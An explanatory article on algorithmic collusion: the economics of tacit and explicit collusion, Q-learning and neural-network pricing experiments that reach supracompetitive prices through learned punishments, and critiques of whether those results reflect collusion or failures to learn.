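# Algorithmic collusion among learning pricing agents

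## What counts as collusion between sellers?

Algorithmic collusion is a term from economics and competition law for high prices that arise when competing sellers leave pricing to software. Regulators find it hardest to deal with cases where nobody arranges the high prices. Each seller installs a program to maximize profit, and the programs arrive at high prices on their own. By 2015, over a third of the vendors of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing, according to a study cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Most later work starts from the experiment in that 2020 paper. Calvano and colleagues put simple learning programs into a simulated market, gave them no way to exchange messages, and found that prices settled well above the competitive level. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer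 (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later found high prices among pricing agents built on language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

Economists use "collusion" in two senses, and some of the experiments fit only one of them. The distinction comes from the theory of how a few sellers compete on price.

### Price competition played once

Suppose two shops sell similar goods. Each sets its price once, without knowing the other's, and then customers buy. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If the goods are identical, the cheaper shop takes every customer, so each shop has a reason to undercut the other until the price reaches cost. But most goods are not identical, and some customers will pay a little more at the shop they prefer. A price cut then wins only some of the rival's customers, so the undercutting stops above cost.

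The competitive price, or Bertrand–Nash price, is the price at which no seller gains by changing only its own price. It can include a substantial profit margin. The monopoly price is the one that maximizes the sellers' joint profit, as a single owner of all the sellers would do. Any price above the competitive price is supracompetitive, whatever the cause.

### The standard test market

Much of the experimental work uses one small market, which Calvano and colleagues set up and Fish and colleagues took over with only a change of units. It has two sellers. Each can make its product at a cost of 1 per unit, and each product has a quality of 2. Buyers may also buy nothing, an outside option with a value of 0. A differentiation parameter of 0.25 measures how much buyers' personal tastes matter next to price; at values close to zero the products become perfect substitutes. If the sellers charge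 p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. Economists call this logit demand. The quantity q₁ is the share of all potential buyers who choose the first seller, and the 1 at the end of the denominator stands for those who buy nothing.

The competitive price in this market is 1.473 and the monopoly price 1.925, figures that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, also report for their replication. The formula gives the profits for one period:

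| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Best undercut of a rival at the monopoly price | 1.662 | 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.201 |
| Charging the monopoly price alone | 1.925 | 1.473 | 0.118 | 0.368 |

Both sellers would earn about 50% more at the monopoly price of 1.925 than at the competitive price of 1.473. Buyers would pay 31% more, and the share of them who buy nothing would rise from about 6% to 27%. But if the sellers set prices only once, each would gain by undercutting the monopoly price. A seller that expects its rival to charge 1.925 earns the most by charging 1.662. The best response to 1.662 is 1.555, the best response to 1.555 is 1.508, and the sequence converges to 1.473. A seller would also lose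 by raising its price alone, since charging 1.925 while its rival stays at 1.473 would reduce its profit by nearly half.

To compare outcomes across markets, Calvano and colleagues rescale profit into the profit gain, written Δ:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the test market, Δ is (average profit − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229). It equals 0 when average profit is at the competitive level (0.2229) and 1 when it is at the monopoly level (0.3375).

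Δ rises faster than price because profit changes little near the monopoly price. If both sellers charge 1.70, halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, Δ is already about 0.71. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rescale price instead of profit, and a value of two-thirds on their index corresponds to a Δ of about 0.86. Δ can also be above zero without collusion, because the learning programs in these experiments choose from a list of 15 prices that does not contain the exact competitive price. Calvano and colleagues calculate that sellers who use the nearest listed price above it would show a Δ of about 0.12.

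### Why repetition lets high prices last

Because shops open again the next day, a seller deciding whether to cut its price must consider how its rival will respond. Suppose both sellers charge 1.925 as long as neither has ever charged less, and charge 1.473 from then on if either does. This rule, called a grim trigger, is the simplest example of a reward-punishment scheme, in which a seller responds to a rival's price cut with low prices and to its cooperation with high ones.

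A seller who considers an undercut now has to weigh one good period against all the later ones. How it weighs them depends on the discount factor δ, the weight that it gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Cooperation yields 0.337 in every period, which is worth 0.337/(1 − δ) in total. An undercut yields 0.412 once and 0.223 in every period afterwards, worth 0.412 + δ × 0.223/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worth more if

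δ > (0.412 − 0.337) / (0.412 − 0.223) = 0.075 / 0.189

which is about 0.4 (0.393 with unrounded profits). Calvano and colleagues give the same threshold. Their programs have a δ of 0.95, far above it. At that value cooperation is worth 6.75 and an undercut 4.65.

The threat also has to be believable. A seller who must hurt itself to punish a rival might decide not to when the time comes. The grim trigger is believable because the punishment is for both sellers to charge the competitive price, and at that price neither gains by doing anything else.

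Punishment need not last forever. With a δ of 0.95, a single period at the competitive price followed by a return to 1.925 is enough, because it costs the undercutter 0.109 in discounted profit, more than the 0.074 gained by undercutting. Sellers must be more patient for shorter punishments to work, and this one works only if δ is above about 0.65. In the 1980s the economist Dilip Abreu worked out more elaborate schemes, in which a seller who fails to carry out its part of a punishment triggers a new one.

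The same reasoning applies to prices other than the monopoly price. James Friedman proved in 1971 that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the one-shot equilibrium does. Results like his are called folk theorems because game theorists knew the original one in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. In the test market, sellers can therefore sustain any common price above 1.473 and up to 1.925 if δ is close enough to 1. Modest increases need very little patience. For a common price of 1.60, the grim trigger works with a δ of only about 0.1.

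Charging 1.473 in every period is an equilibrium of the repeated game as well. The folk theorem therefore shows which prices can last, but not which of them sellers will reach. The argument also works only if the future is open-ended. If both sellers knew which day was the last, neither would fear later punishment for undercutting on that day, so both would charge the competitive price. Since they would do so whatever happened the day before, they would have no punishment to fear on that day either, and so on back to the first day.

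### High prices, tacit collusion and explicit collusion

A reward-punishment scheme works only if each seller expects the others to follow it. In explicit collusion, sellers form that expectation by communicating or agreeing. For example, their managers might meet to settle on a price and perhaps on how to punish cheats. In tacit collusion, each seller keeps its price high without an agreement because of how it expects rivals to react. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes it as the ability of a small group of sellers to coordinate on higher prices or profits even without an explicit agreement.

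American makers of turbine generators colluded both explicitly and tacitly within a few years, according to the Economics Observatory, a website where economists write for the public. A court convicted General Electric and Westinghouse of explicit collusion in 1960, and prices fell by half over the next three years. General Electric then published its price book, announced its pricing policy and waited. Westinghouse followed, and both firms' prices and profits rose without any secret meetings.

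High prices can also arise without collusion of either kind. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) gives the example of firms that lobby a government for a minimum price above the competitive level. If they succeed, they all charge supracompetitive prices, but regulation keeps them from undercutting each other, rather than fear of how rivals would react.

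Any of these arrangements can involve software. Managers who agree on a price and then have a program enforce it are colluding explicitly, with the program as a tool. In autonomous algorithmic collusion, the sellers' programs learn to reach supracompetitive outcomes that no human designed them to produce. The term describes only how the prices arose, and definitions differ on whether a reward-punishment scheme must also sustain them.

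### Two definitions of algorithmic collusion

Harrington takes the narrow view. For him collusion means that firms use strategies which reward a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing from it. High prices are what such strategies produce, and he declines to treat the product as the thing itself. He compares collusion to a contract that enforces itself: it lays down what each firm must do and what happens if it does not, and since no court will enforce it, obeying has to be in each firm's own interest. He also requires a mutual understanding among the firms that they are all using such a strategy, a condition that is easier to apply to managers than to programs. (Collusion in this sense is still not automatically illegal, since American courts look for an agreement.)

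Calvano and colleagues adopt Harrington's view because high prices alone don't establish collusion. A seller who charges too much might be deterred from cutting its price, or it might have failed to notice that a cut would raise its profit. Only a reward-punishment scheme rules out such a mistake.

Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn take the broad view in a 2024 paper on the state of the field. They think it premature to define algorithmic collusion precisely and propose to use the term whenever learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes "without human design to produce those outcomes". This definition does not require threats or punishments. Fish and colleagues quote it and say they use the term in the same sense. Harrington put his name to both the narrow and the broad definitions, which suggests that they serve different purposes. The narrow one is part of a proposal for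 what the law should prohibit, while the broad one describes a field of research whose mechanisms were still in dispute.

Learning programs can raise prices without any threat of punishment, as an experiment from 2008 shows. The computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak had programs choose how much to produce, with the price depending on total output. The programs produced less than the one-shot equilibrium quantity, which pushed the price up, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. But in some runs the programs had no memory of past actions and gave no weight to future profit. A seller without memory cannot punish a rival, because it does not know what the rival did, and a seller that ignores the future has no reason to fear punishment. Calvano and colleagues point out that output fell even further in these runs than in the runs with memory and foresight.

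Under the broad definition, this is clearly algorithmic collusion, since the outcome was supracompetitive and nobody designed it. It is not collusion under the narrow definition, because each program could have earned more by producing more but had not learned to do so.

Programs that remember past prices are harder to classify, because one has to find out whether their reactions would make an undercut unprofitable. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained a more modern kind of learning program in a market of the same type and found that learned punishments made one-period undercuts unprofitable in 36% of simulations. Under a strict reading, the narrow definition covers only those simulations. But when prices were high without effective punishment, the gain from undercutting was typically only hundredths of a percent, and it seems odd to let so small a gain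 decide whether two sellers are colluding. In the standard test market, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's programs kept prices high and appeared to punish price cuts, but the best available deviation would have raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average.

The main argument for the broad definition is that buyers pay the same high price whether or not it meets the narrow one. Calvano and colleagues defend the narrow definition by arguing that firms would soon drop programs that grossly fail to optimize, so high prices caused by such failures would hardly become a matter for antitrust. This assumes that someone would notice the failure, but a firm whose profits have risen may not look for one.

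The choice of definition also affects remedies. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion by its outcome, as profits above the one-shot equilibrium level at the expense of a third party, but proposes to prevent it by detecting and dismantling the punishments behind it. This can work where punishments keep prices up, but it would do nothing against sellers like the memoryless ones of 2008, which have no punishments to dismantle.

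## How do Q-learning sellers learn to keep prices high?

Calvano and colleagues built their sellers on Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, records the reward from each, and comes to choose the successful ones more often. The sellers start with no knowledge of demand and no theory of how a rival behaves. They observe the rival's last price, among other things. Economists know little about the pricing software that firms use, so any choice of algorithm is partly a guess, but Q-learning is popular among computer scientists and a few parameters describe it completely.

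### The table and the update rule

A Q-learning seller keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each price it could charge. In the main experiment, the state consists only of both sellers' prices in the previous period. Each seller chooses among 15 equally spaced prices, from 1.43, just under the competitive price of 1.473, to 1.97, just over the monopoly price of 1.925. The two sellers' prices can combine in 225 ways, so each table has 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 entries.

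Each entry in the Q-table estimates the seller's total discounted profit if it charges that entry's price now and the best price it knows of in every later period. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, charging the competitive price forever is worth about 4.5, and charging the monopoly price forever is worth about 6.75. Each entry starts at what its price would earn against a rival that chose prices at random.

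After each period the program changes a single entry, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the next state)

Here α is the learning rate, the weight given to the latest experience. Suppose that α is 0.15, the current entry is 5.00, the seller earns 0.34, and the highest entry in the row for the new state is 5.20. The value of the price based on the latest experience is then 0.34 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.28, and the new entry is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 5.28 = 5.04.

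Learning is slow because this update moves the entry only 15% of the way to 5.28, and it would take 15 visits with the same result to close nine-tenths of the gap. The other 3,374 entries have not changed. The 5.28 is also provisional, since it depends on the 5.20, which the program is still estimating. A higher α would make each step bigger, but new results would then overwrite earlier ones too quickly while both sellers are still trying out prices at random.

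The last term of the rule lets the table reflect punishments that nobody programmed. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78, the most common price in the sessions where they settled on the same one. Each earns 0.3223 per period, which is worth 6.45 in total. A seller that cut its price to 1.58 would earn 0.353 at once, but it would also move the market into a new state, in which last period's prices were 1.58 and 1.78. If the rival tends to charge low prices in that state, the seller's entries for it gradually reflect the poor profits that follow. Once the highest of those entries is below about 6.41, cutting the price is worth less than staying at 1.78. A mild punishment is enough, because 6.41 is only half a percent less than 6.45.

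### Exploration and the design of the experiment

A program that always charged the price with the highest entry might never learn that another price is better. So with some probability, it ignores the table and picks one of the 15 prices at random. In period t this probability is e^(−βt), so every choice is random at first, and random choices become rare faster when β is larger. Calvano and colleagues report most of their detailed results for an α of 0.15 and a β of 4 × 10⁻⁶. At that β, the probability halves about every 173,000 periods and falls below 2% after a million.

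Exploration by one seller also makes learning harder for the other, because while one program chooses at random, its rival is learning to respond to behavior that will not last. Q-learning provably finds the best strategy for a single learner in a stable environment, under fairly mild conditions. The proof doesn't carry over to two learners, because each one's best strategy changes whenever the other's behavior does. Nobody could say in advance whether the programs would stop changing their strategies, or whether they would respond well to each other if they did, so the economists had to run the simulations and check.

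The simulations covered a grid of 100 × 100 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 sessions at each. In every session, two identical programs played each other until neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions reached this point, after about 400,000 periods when exploration was limited and several million when it was very extensive.

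### What the programs settled on

Across the grid, the sellers captured on average 70 to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring (a Δ of 0.70 to 0.90). At the representative setting, the average was 0.85. Prices seldom reached the monopoly level. When both sellers settled on the same price, it was between 1.70 and 1.85 in about three-quarters of cases.

The programs started out identical, but they ended up charging the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In another 37%, each charged its own constant price. In the rest, prices cycled, usually over two periods. Calvano and colleagues suggest that the two-period cycles may alternate around a price missing from the list of 15. The longer cycles, which occurred in 12% of sessions, look more like poor coordination. Their average Δ was lower, at 0.79, and the sellers almost never played an equilibrium.

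To test for equilibrium, the economists held one seller's final strategy fixed, calculated the best response to it, and compared that with what the other seller did. Both sellers were playing a best response in 50.5% of sessions at the representative setting, and in the rest they usually came close. Across all sessions, a seller lost on average about 0.2% of its discounted profit by not playing a best response. Some of these losses arose because the ideal price lay between two prices on the list. Average Δ was almost the same in the equilibrium sessions as in all sessions, so by this test the high prices do not depend on sellers' mistakes.

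Equilibrium was less common when exploration faded quickly, since the programs then had little chance to learn. The test for equilibrium also covers only the states that the sellers keep visiting once they have settled. In states that would arise only after a seller departed from the usual prices, the programs' responses were hardly ever all optimal, though the average loss over all 225 states was under 2%. A theorist who requires a threat to be fully believable would reject most of the strategies. Programs that learn by trial and error have little experience of rare states, so it would be surprising if they responded perfectly in them.

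### The forced price cut

The equilibrium test shows whether a seller could do better against its rival's strategy, but not how the rival would respond to a price cut. To find out, Calvano and colleagues took the programs after they had converged and overrode one seller's choice for a single period, making it charge the price that would earn the most in that period given the rival's current price. From the next period on, both programs again chose prices from their tables.

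When one seller undercut the other, the rival cut its price in response. In most cases, prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that undercut earned less discounted profit than if it had left its price alone.

In the sessions at 1.78, for example, the economists forced one seller to cut its price to various levels between 1.43 and 1.74, and the rival's response hardly depended on the size of the cut. In the next period the rival charged about 1.54 on average, while the seller that had made the cut charged between 1.55 and 1.58. By a rough calculation from the test market's demand formula, a cut from 1.78 to 1.58 earns the undercutter an extra 0.03. One period later, with both sellers near 1.55, each earns about 0.25 instead of 0.32, which costs the undercutter about twice what it gained in that period alone. Over the whole episode,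 forced cuts from 1.78 reduced the undercutter's discounted profit by 3 to 4%.

After a small cut, for example to 1.74, both sellers went well below the forced price before coming back up. This makes sense as punishment but is hard to explain if the market was merely drifting back to its resting point. The undercutter's behavior also suggests punishment. It lowered its price further as soon as it had control again, even though the rival's price had still been high in the period before, because its table already reflected the low prices that usually follow a cut.

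The programs need only one period of memory to carry out a punishment that lasts several periods, because the previous period's prices show how far it has progressed. Each pair of low prices leads to another pair, until the sellers return to their old prices. In 92% of sessions, the programs returned to their long-run prices from all 225 possible states, including those in which both sellers had departed from the usual price. Their strategies resemble the schemes that Dilip Abreu worked out, although the first punishment is milder than it could be and the return is gradual.

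None of the programs learned a grim trigger, in which one price cut ends cooperation for good. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to exploration. Each program eventually tries a low price at random, and two sellers with grim triggers would then keep prices low until both happened to raise them at the same time. With that much random experimentation, only strategies that restart cooperation after a price cut last.

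The economists also found that Δ was higher at grid points where the rival cut its price by a larger percentage (a correlation of 0.76), and they count this as further evidence of tacit collusion. Part of the correlation may be arithmetic, because at the representative setting the rival dropped to about 1.55 from almost any starting price, so a higher starting price meant a larger percentage cut. The finding that price cuts lose money is more important, but it is disputed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found profitable deviations even where the rival's reaction looked much the same.

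### Sellers that cannot punish or do not care

If punishment keeps prices high, they should fall when punishment is impossible. Calvano and colleagues tested this first by removing the programs' memory, so that no program could punish a rival's earlier price cut. Δ fell to slightly above 0.12, the level that gaps in the price list can produce by themselves. These programs came much closer to competition than the memoryless ones in Waltman and Kaymak's 2008 experiment.

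The second test kept the sellers' memory but made them less patient. As δ fell, Δ declined smoothly, from more than 0.80 to 0.16 at a δ of 0.35. In theory, grim triggers could sustain a common price of 1.60 even at that δ, which corresponds to a higher Δ of about 0.43.

When δ fell further, Δ rose a little, contrary to theory. The economists believe this is a side effect of the update rule. Once the Q-table has settled, the weight of new profit relative to old information is roughly α × (1 − δ). With an α of 0.15, this weight is 0.0075 when δ is 0.95 and 0.15 when δ is zero. Programs with a low δ therefore revise their estimates much faster, which can disrupt learning while the rival is still exploring.

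Removing the memory also shrinks the table from 3,375 entries to 15, so the program has far less to learn. The tests show that these programs can find the competitive price in a simple problem, but they are weaker evidence about why programs with a large table fail to find it.

### More sellers, unequal costs and random demand

Calvano and colleagues then changed the market one feature at a time, keeping α and β at the representative setting.

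| Market | Average Δ |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost is 0.50 instead of 1 | 0.76 |
| One seller's cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.71 |
| Random demand, smaller shocks | 0.80 |
| Random demand, larger shocks | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |
| Products are perfect substitutes | Above 0.77 |
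| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |

Economists expect collusion to be harder with more sellers, and Δ fell as sellers were added. But additional sellers also enlarge the table, to about 50,000 entries with three and more than 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stayed the same. When three sellers explored more and learned more gradually, Δ rose to about 0.75, so part of the decline came from insufficient learning. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four. In some later experiments, however, groups of three or four people did about as well as the programs.

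Unequal costs make it harder for sellers to agree on how to divide the profit. Maximizing joint profit would require the low-cost seller to sell more and the high-cost seller to sell less, which might leave the high-cost seller with less profit than under competition. Human cartels can solve this with side payments, but the programs cannot make them. The programs instead settled on prices that gave the high-cost seller a disproportionate share of the gain and kept joint profit below its maximum. When one seller's cost was 0.25 and the other's was 1, the high-cost seller's ratio of profit to competitive profit was 44% higher than its rival's. Much of the drop in Δ reflects this compromise rather than a failure to coordinate.

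In the tests with random demand, the attractiveness of buying nothing varied from period to period, and the programs set their prices without observing it first. This had little effect on the results. The hardest case was a market that one seller joined and left at random, staying for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 periods at a time. There, the programs reached equilibrium in fewer than 10% of sessions, their punishments were mild, and a sizable fraction of price cuts were profitable. The experiments tested these complications separately, but real markets usually combine several of them.

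### Learning time and new rivals

At the middle of the grid, the programs took 850,000 periods on average to converge, or about eight years if sellers changed their prices every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique in *Management Science*, objects that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. But in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, profits exceeded what competitive pricing mixed with random exploration would yield long before the programs stopped learning, though only slightly at first.

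Firms could also train their programs in simulation, where a session takes a few seconds of computing time. This works well for board games, because a good move is good against almost anyone. Pricing is different because two sellers have to coordinate, and different pairs may learn to do so in different ways.

The economists tested this by pairing converged programs with new partners and switching off exploration. Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of the coordination had been specific to the old pair. The new pairs then settled in less than a tenth of the original time, with Δ recovering to somewhat below 0.85. It returned to the original level when the economists switched exploration back on. Training a program in advance would therefore save a firm much time, but the program would still have to learn about its actual rival in the market. Because the new partners were programs of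 the same kind, the result is weak evidence of how a trained program would fare against different software.

### Sellers that take turns

Competing sellers rarely change their prices at the same moment. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) had two Q-learning sellers take turns setting prices in a market that the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole had analyzed in 1988. The products are identical and cost nothing to make, and the cheaper seller serves the whole market. The seven possible prices run from 0 to 1 in steps of one-sixth, and joint profit is highest at 0.5. On its turn, a seller sees the price that its rival has just set and will keep for one more period. The program needs no other information, so its table has 49 entries, one for each combination of the rival's price and its own.

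In 667 of 1,000 runs, the sellers reached what Klein calls a collusive equilibrium, in which each plays a best response to the other and profits exceed a competitive benchmark. His benchmark is stricter than pricing at cost, because even the most competitive patient sellers in this market would sometimes raise their prices. In 241 of the runs, the sellers charged the price that maximizes joint profit.

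Klein forced a price cut in those 241 runs. Prices spiralled downward, and the undercutter made a higher profit at first but lost money overall. In each run, the price then jumped straight back to the monopoly level after a few periods. The average price across runs rose gradually only because these jumps came at different times.

When sellers could choose among 25 prices instead of seven, almost no run ended in equilibrium. The sellers undercut each other in small steps until one of them raised its price sharply, and then the undercutting began again. This pattern, called an Edgeworth cycle, is familiar from retail gasoline markets. In Maskin and Tirole's theory, either seller may raise its price, since both choose partly at random. In the simulations, the same seller always raised its price, while the other waited for the increase and profited from it. Average profits stayed above the competitive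 benchmark, but the less profitable seller was not playing a best response.

Such cycles count as algorithmic collusion under the broad definition but not under Harrington's narrow one. So in this market, the evidence for collusion in the narrow sense depends on sellers having very few prices to choose from. In Calvano and colleagues' market, by contrast, Δ was still 0.70 with 100 possible prices. Klein adds that his programs did no better than human players did in an earlier experiment with the same kind of market.

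### Hidden output and visible demand

In all of these markets a seller can see what its rival charged. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) studies sellers that lack this information. They choose how much to produce, as in the 2008 experiment, and the market price equals a demand level minus total output. The demand level is 290 or 310 with equal probability. At the one-shot equilibrium, each seller produces 100 units and earns 10,000 on average. Their joint profit is highest when each produces 75 units, which earns each of them 11,250 on average.

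The programs observe only last period's market price, so the table is smaller, with 37 possible prices and 15 possible outputs. A low price might mean that the rival produced too much or that demand was weak, and about a third of the possible prices are consistent with either explanation. A program that never responds to low prices would encourage its rival to produce more, but one that responds to all of them will sometimes punish a rival that didn't overproduce.

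The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter had studied this dilemma in 1984. In their solution, sellers start a temporary price war whenever the price falls below a threshold, whatever the reason. The programs learned a very similar strategy. They responded to a low price with a punishment that was harsh at first and then faded, even when a chance drop in demand had caused the low price. Profits were well above the competitive level but short of the maximum, and they declined as low prices became harder to interpret. Hiding rivals' behavior therefore made collusion less profitable but did not prevent it, at least for programs with enough time to learn.

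More information can also make collusion harder. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, let sellers of identical products see whether demand was high or low before setting prices, as a firm with good forecasts might. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner argued in 1986 that collusion is harder to sustain in booms, because an undercutter wins more customers while the later punishment costs it no more than usual. In their theory, sellers too impatient to resist that gain must lower their prices in booms to make undercutting less tempting.

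With a medium discount factor δ, the programs kept prices fairly high when demand was low and cut them almost to the competitive level when demand was high. A regulator might easily mistake these price cuts during a boom for healthy competition. With a high δ, the programs mostly charged the same supracompetitive price in both conditions, and every possible price cut was unprofitable on average. Punishments were harsher in this market than in the standard one. Prices often fell to the competitive level and stayed there for some time before abruptly rising again.

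In theory, patient sellers should instead charge the monopoly price in each condition, which is higher in a boom. Ye traces the difference to the programs' memory, which holds last period's prices but not last period's demand. A program may therefore be unable to tell a price that was appropriate for weak demand from an undercut, a problem that a single constant price avoids. Ye also tested a market in which only one seller could see demand. That seller's low prices during booms looked like undercutting to the other seller, which set off price wars and left prices low in both conditions.

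Changing costs can cause the same confusion, since a seller whose costs have fallen has a legitimate reason to charge less. Calvano and colleagues wrote that lasting changes in one firm's costs or demand might threaten collusion, but they had not tested this. Ye reports that Gonzalo Ballestero also found algorithmic collusion among sellers that take turns and whose costs vary at random.

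## Is it collusion or a failure to learn?

High prices can come from learned punishment, which is collusion in Harrington's narrow sense, or from programs that never found out that a price cut would pay. Some critics of the Q-learning experiments argue that many of the high prices are mistakes. Others argue that the programs learn too slowly, and under conditions too artificial, to matter to a firm. Calvano and colleagues took up the question themselves in 2023, in a paper entitled *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?*

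### A market with only two prices

*Artificial Collusion*, a detailed critique by Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel, first appeared in 2022 and was published in *Management Science* in June 2026. They reduced the price list of the standard test market to two prices, the competitive price of 1.473 and the monopoly price of 1.925. The two firms' prices from the previous period can then combine in only four ways, and a strategy is a choice of the high or low price for each combination. This gives 16 strategies and 256 pairs of strategies, few enough to check them all, whereas with 15 prices the number of pairs has 530 digits.

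Only three strategies can form an equilibrium, and only if both sellers use the same one: always charging the low price, the grim trigger, and win-stay-lose-shift. Under win-stay-lose-shift, a seller charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last period and the low price otherwise. So after an undercut, both sellers charge the low price once and then return to the high one.

In 1,000 simulations with a δ of 0.95, the sellers ended up with win-stay-lose-shift in 41% of cases, with grim triggers in 2% and with the low price in 4%. The other 53% did not end in an equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so many of the high prices came from pairs in which at least one seller could have done better. Calvano and colleagues had concluded that their programs "systematically learn to collude". These results support a weaker claim without "systematically",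 since over 40% of the simulations ended in strategies that punish price cuts.

Den Boer and colleagues also doubt that a forced price cut is a good test. Suppose seller A never responds to its rival's price cuts, but seller B does. If an experimenter forces A to cut its price, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one, and A has lost money overall. This looks just like a punishment, but the pair is not in equilibrium, because B could charge the low price forever and A would not react.

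The example shows that a test has to cover both sellers. The original experiment's equilibrium test did, and about half of the sessions passed it. In the passing sessions with high prices, undercutting must trigger some form of punishment, because it would otherwise be profitable.

It is less clear whether the programs are punishing anything in the ordinary sense. *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025) reports that Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin found Q-learning sellers in this market responding with low prices to a rival's price increase as well as to a cut. A colluding seller has no obvious reason to punish an increase, which already loses the rival customers, but Frick expects a collusive strategy to punish increases too because they disrupt the equilibrium. The programs may instead charge low prices in any unfamiliar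 situation, which would also explain why their response in the original experiment hardly depended on the size of the cut. Even so, an automatic reaction can deter undercutting just as a deliberate one can, provided it makes the cut unprofitable.

### Timescales that matter to a firm

Den Boer and colleagues calculate that with a discount factor δ of 0.95, everything a seller earns after period 165 contributes less than 0.1% of its discounted profit. The programs need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, and in the first 165 they choose almost entirely at random, with less than one non-random period on average. The high prices therefore come so late that they add almost nothing to the discounted profit the programs are supposed to maximize.

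Random pricing is profitable in this market because most of the 15 listed prices are above the competitive one. Sellers who choose from the list at random earn 0.280 per period on average, which corresponds to a Δ of about 0.5. If the list were spread evenly around the competitive price, they would earn 0.172, over a fifth less than under competition. So any early gain comes from the experimenters' choice of prices, not from learning.

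However, the figure of 165 periods depends on an unrealistic δ. If prices change every five minutes, 165 periods are about 14 hours, and firms care about profits beyond that. A realistic δ for such short periods is extremely close to 1. A δ of 0.999975 would extend the relevant future to just over 400,000 periods, but Q-learning performs poorly with such values. In the two-price market, the share of simulations that end in punishment strategies falls to zero as δ approaches 1. Den Boer and colleagues suspect that the entries in the Q-table then need to change by more than they can before exploration fades.

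Random choices also explain why learning is slow. While a rival chooses most of its prices at random, rewarding or punishing it achieves nothing. In the two-price market, win-stay-lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only when the probability of a random choice falls below 29%, after 12,308 periods. By then both programs usually prefer the low price. They can discover that the high price is more profitable only if both try it by chance in the same period, perhaps several times. The probability of this in any one period is about 2% at that point and less than 0.01% by period 40,000.

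Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, estimates that the original programs would take more than three years on average to learn, even with 30 price changes an hour, the most that Amazon's interface for sellers allowed.

### Faster learning with neural networks

Frick tested whether a more modern program can learn sooner. His sellers use soft actor-critic, in which one neural network, the critic, estimates how profitable each price is in the long run, and another, the actor, sets the price. Q-learning treats 1.58 and 1.62 as unrelated options, but a neural network that learns something about 1.58 also revises its estimate for 1.62. The program stores past periods and learns from them repeatedly. It also learns how much to explore, so it can experiment less where it has already found a good price. It maximizes average profit, which avoids having to choose a δ.

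These sellers reached supracompetitive prices within 50,000 periods, about a seventeenth of the Q-learning average. That is half a year if prices change every five minutes, but nearly six years if they change every hour, as Frick assumes. In the first version of the paper, in April 2026, Frick claimed that the learning time matched what economists observe in real markets. In the October revision, Frick is more cautious and notes that learning would still take years with hourly price changes.

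The sellers' average Δ was about 0.30, with a range from 0.10 to 0.60. Random choices from the standard price list would produce a higher average, about 0.5, so the profits alone are not evidence of coordination. The case for collusion depends on what happened after a price cut.

Frick trained 100 pairs of sellers and then forced each seller in turn to make the price cut that would earn the most in a single period. The cut lost money in 36% of these tests (95% confidence interval 30 to 43%). Because this figure counts sellers separately, the share of pairs in which neither seller could gain from a cut is at most 36%. Earlier in training, after 10,000 periods, the figure was 41%, even though prices were still near the competitive level. Undercutting gains little at those prices, so a cut can lose money even if the sellers haven't learned to punish it.

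The sellers' behavior after the cut is better evidence. In the cases that passed, the rival matched the low price and the two sellers then raised their prices together in small steps. Frick found this pattern in the individual runs as well as in the average. In 83% of these cases, the cut still lost money when the seller repeated it for five periods. He had selected these cases because the cut had lost money, so one would expect some retaliation. The cases still show that programs of this kind can learn to punish a price cut without any knowledge of demand or instruction to collude.

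In the other 64% of tests, undercutting was profitable. In about a fifth of the simulations with profitable cuts, the rival punished the cut too weakly to deter it. Most of the rest seem to be failures to learn, in which a seller kept its price high although its rival would not have retaliated.

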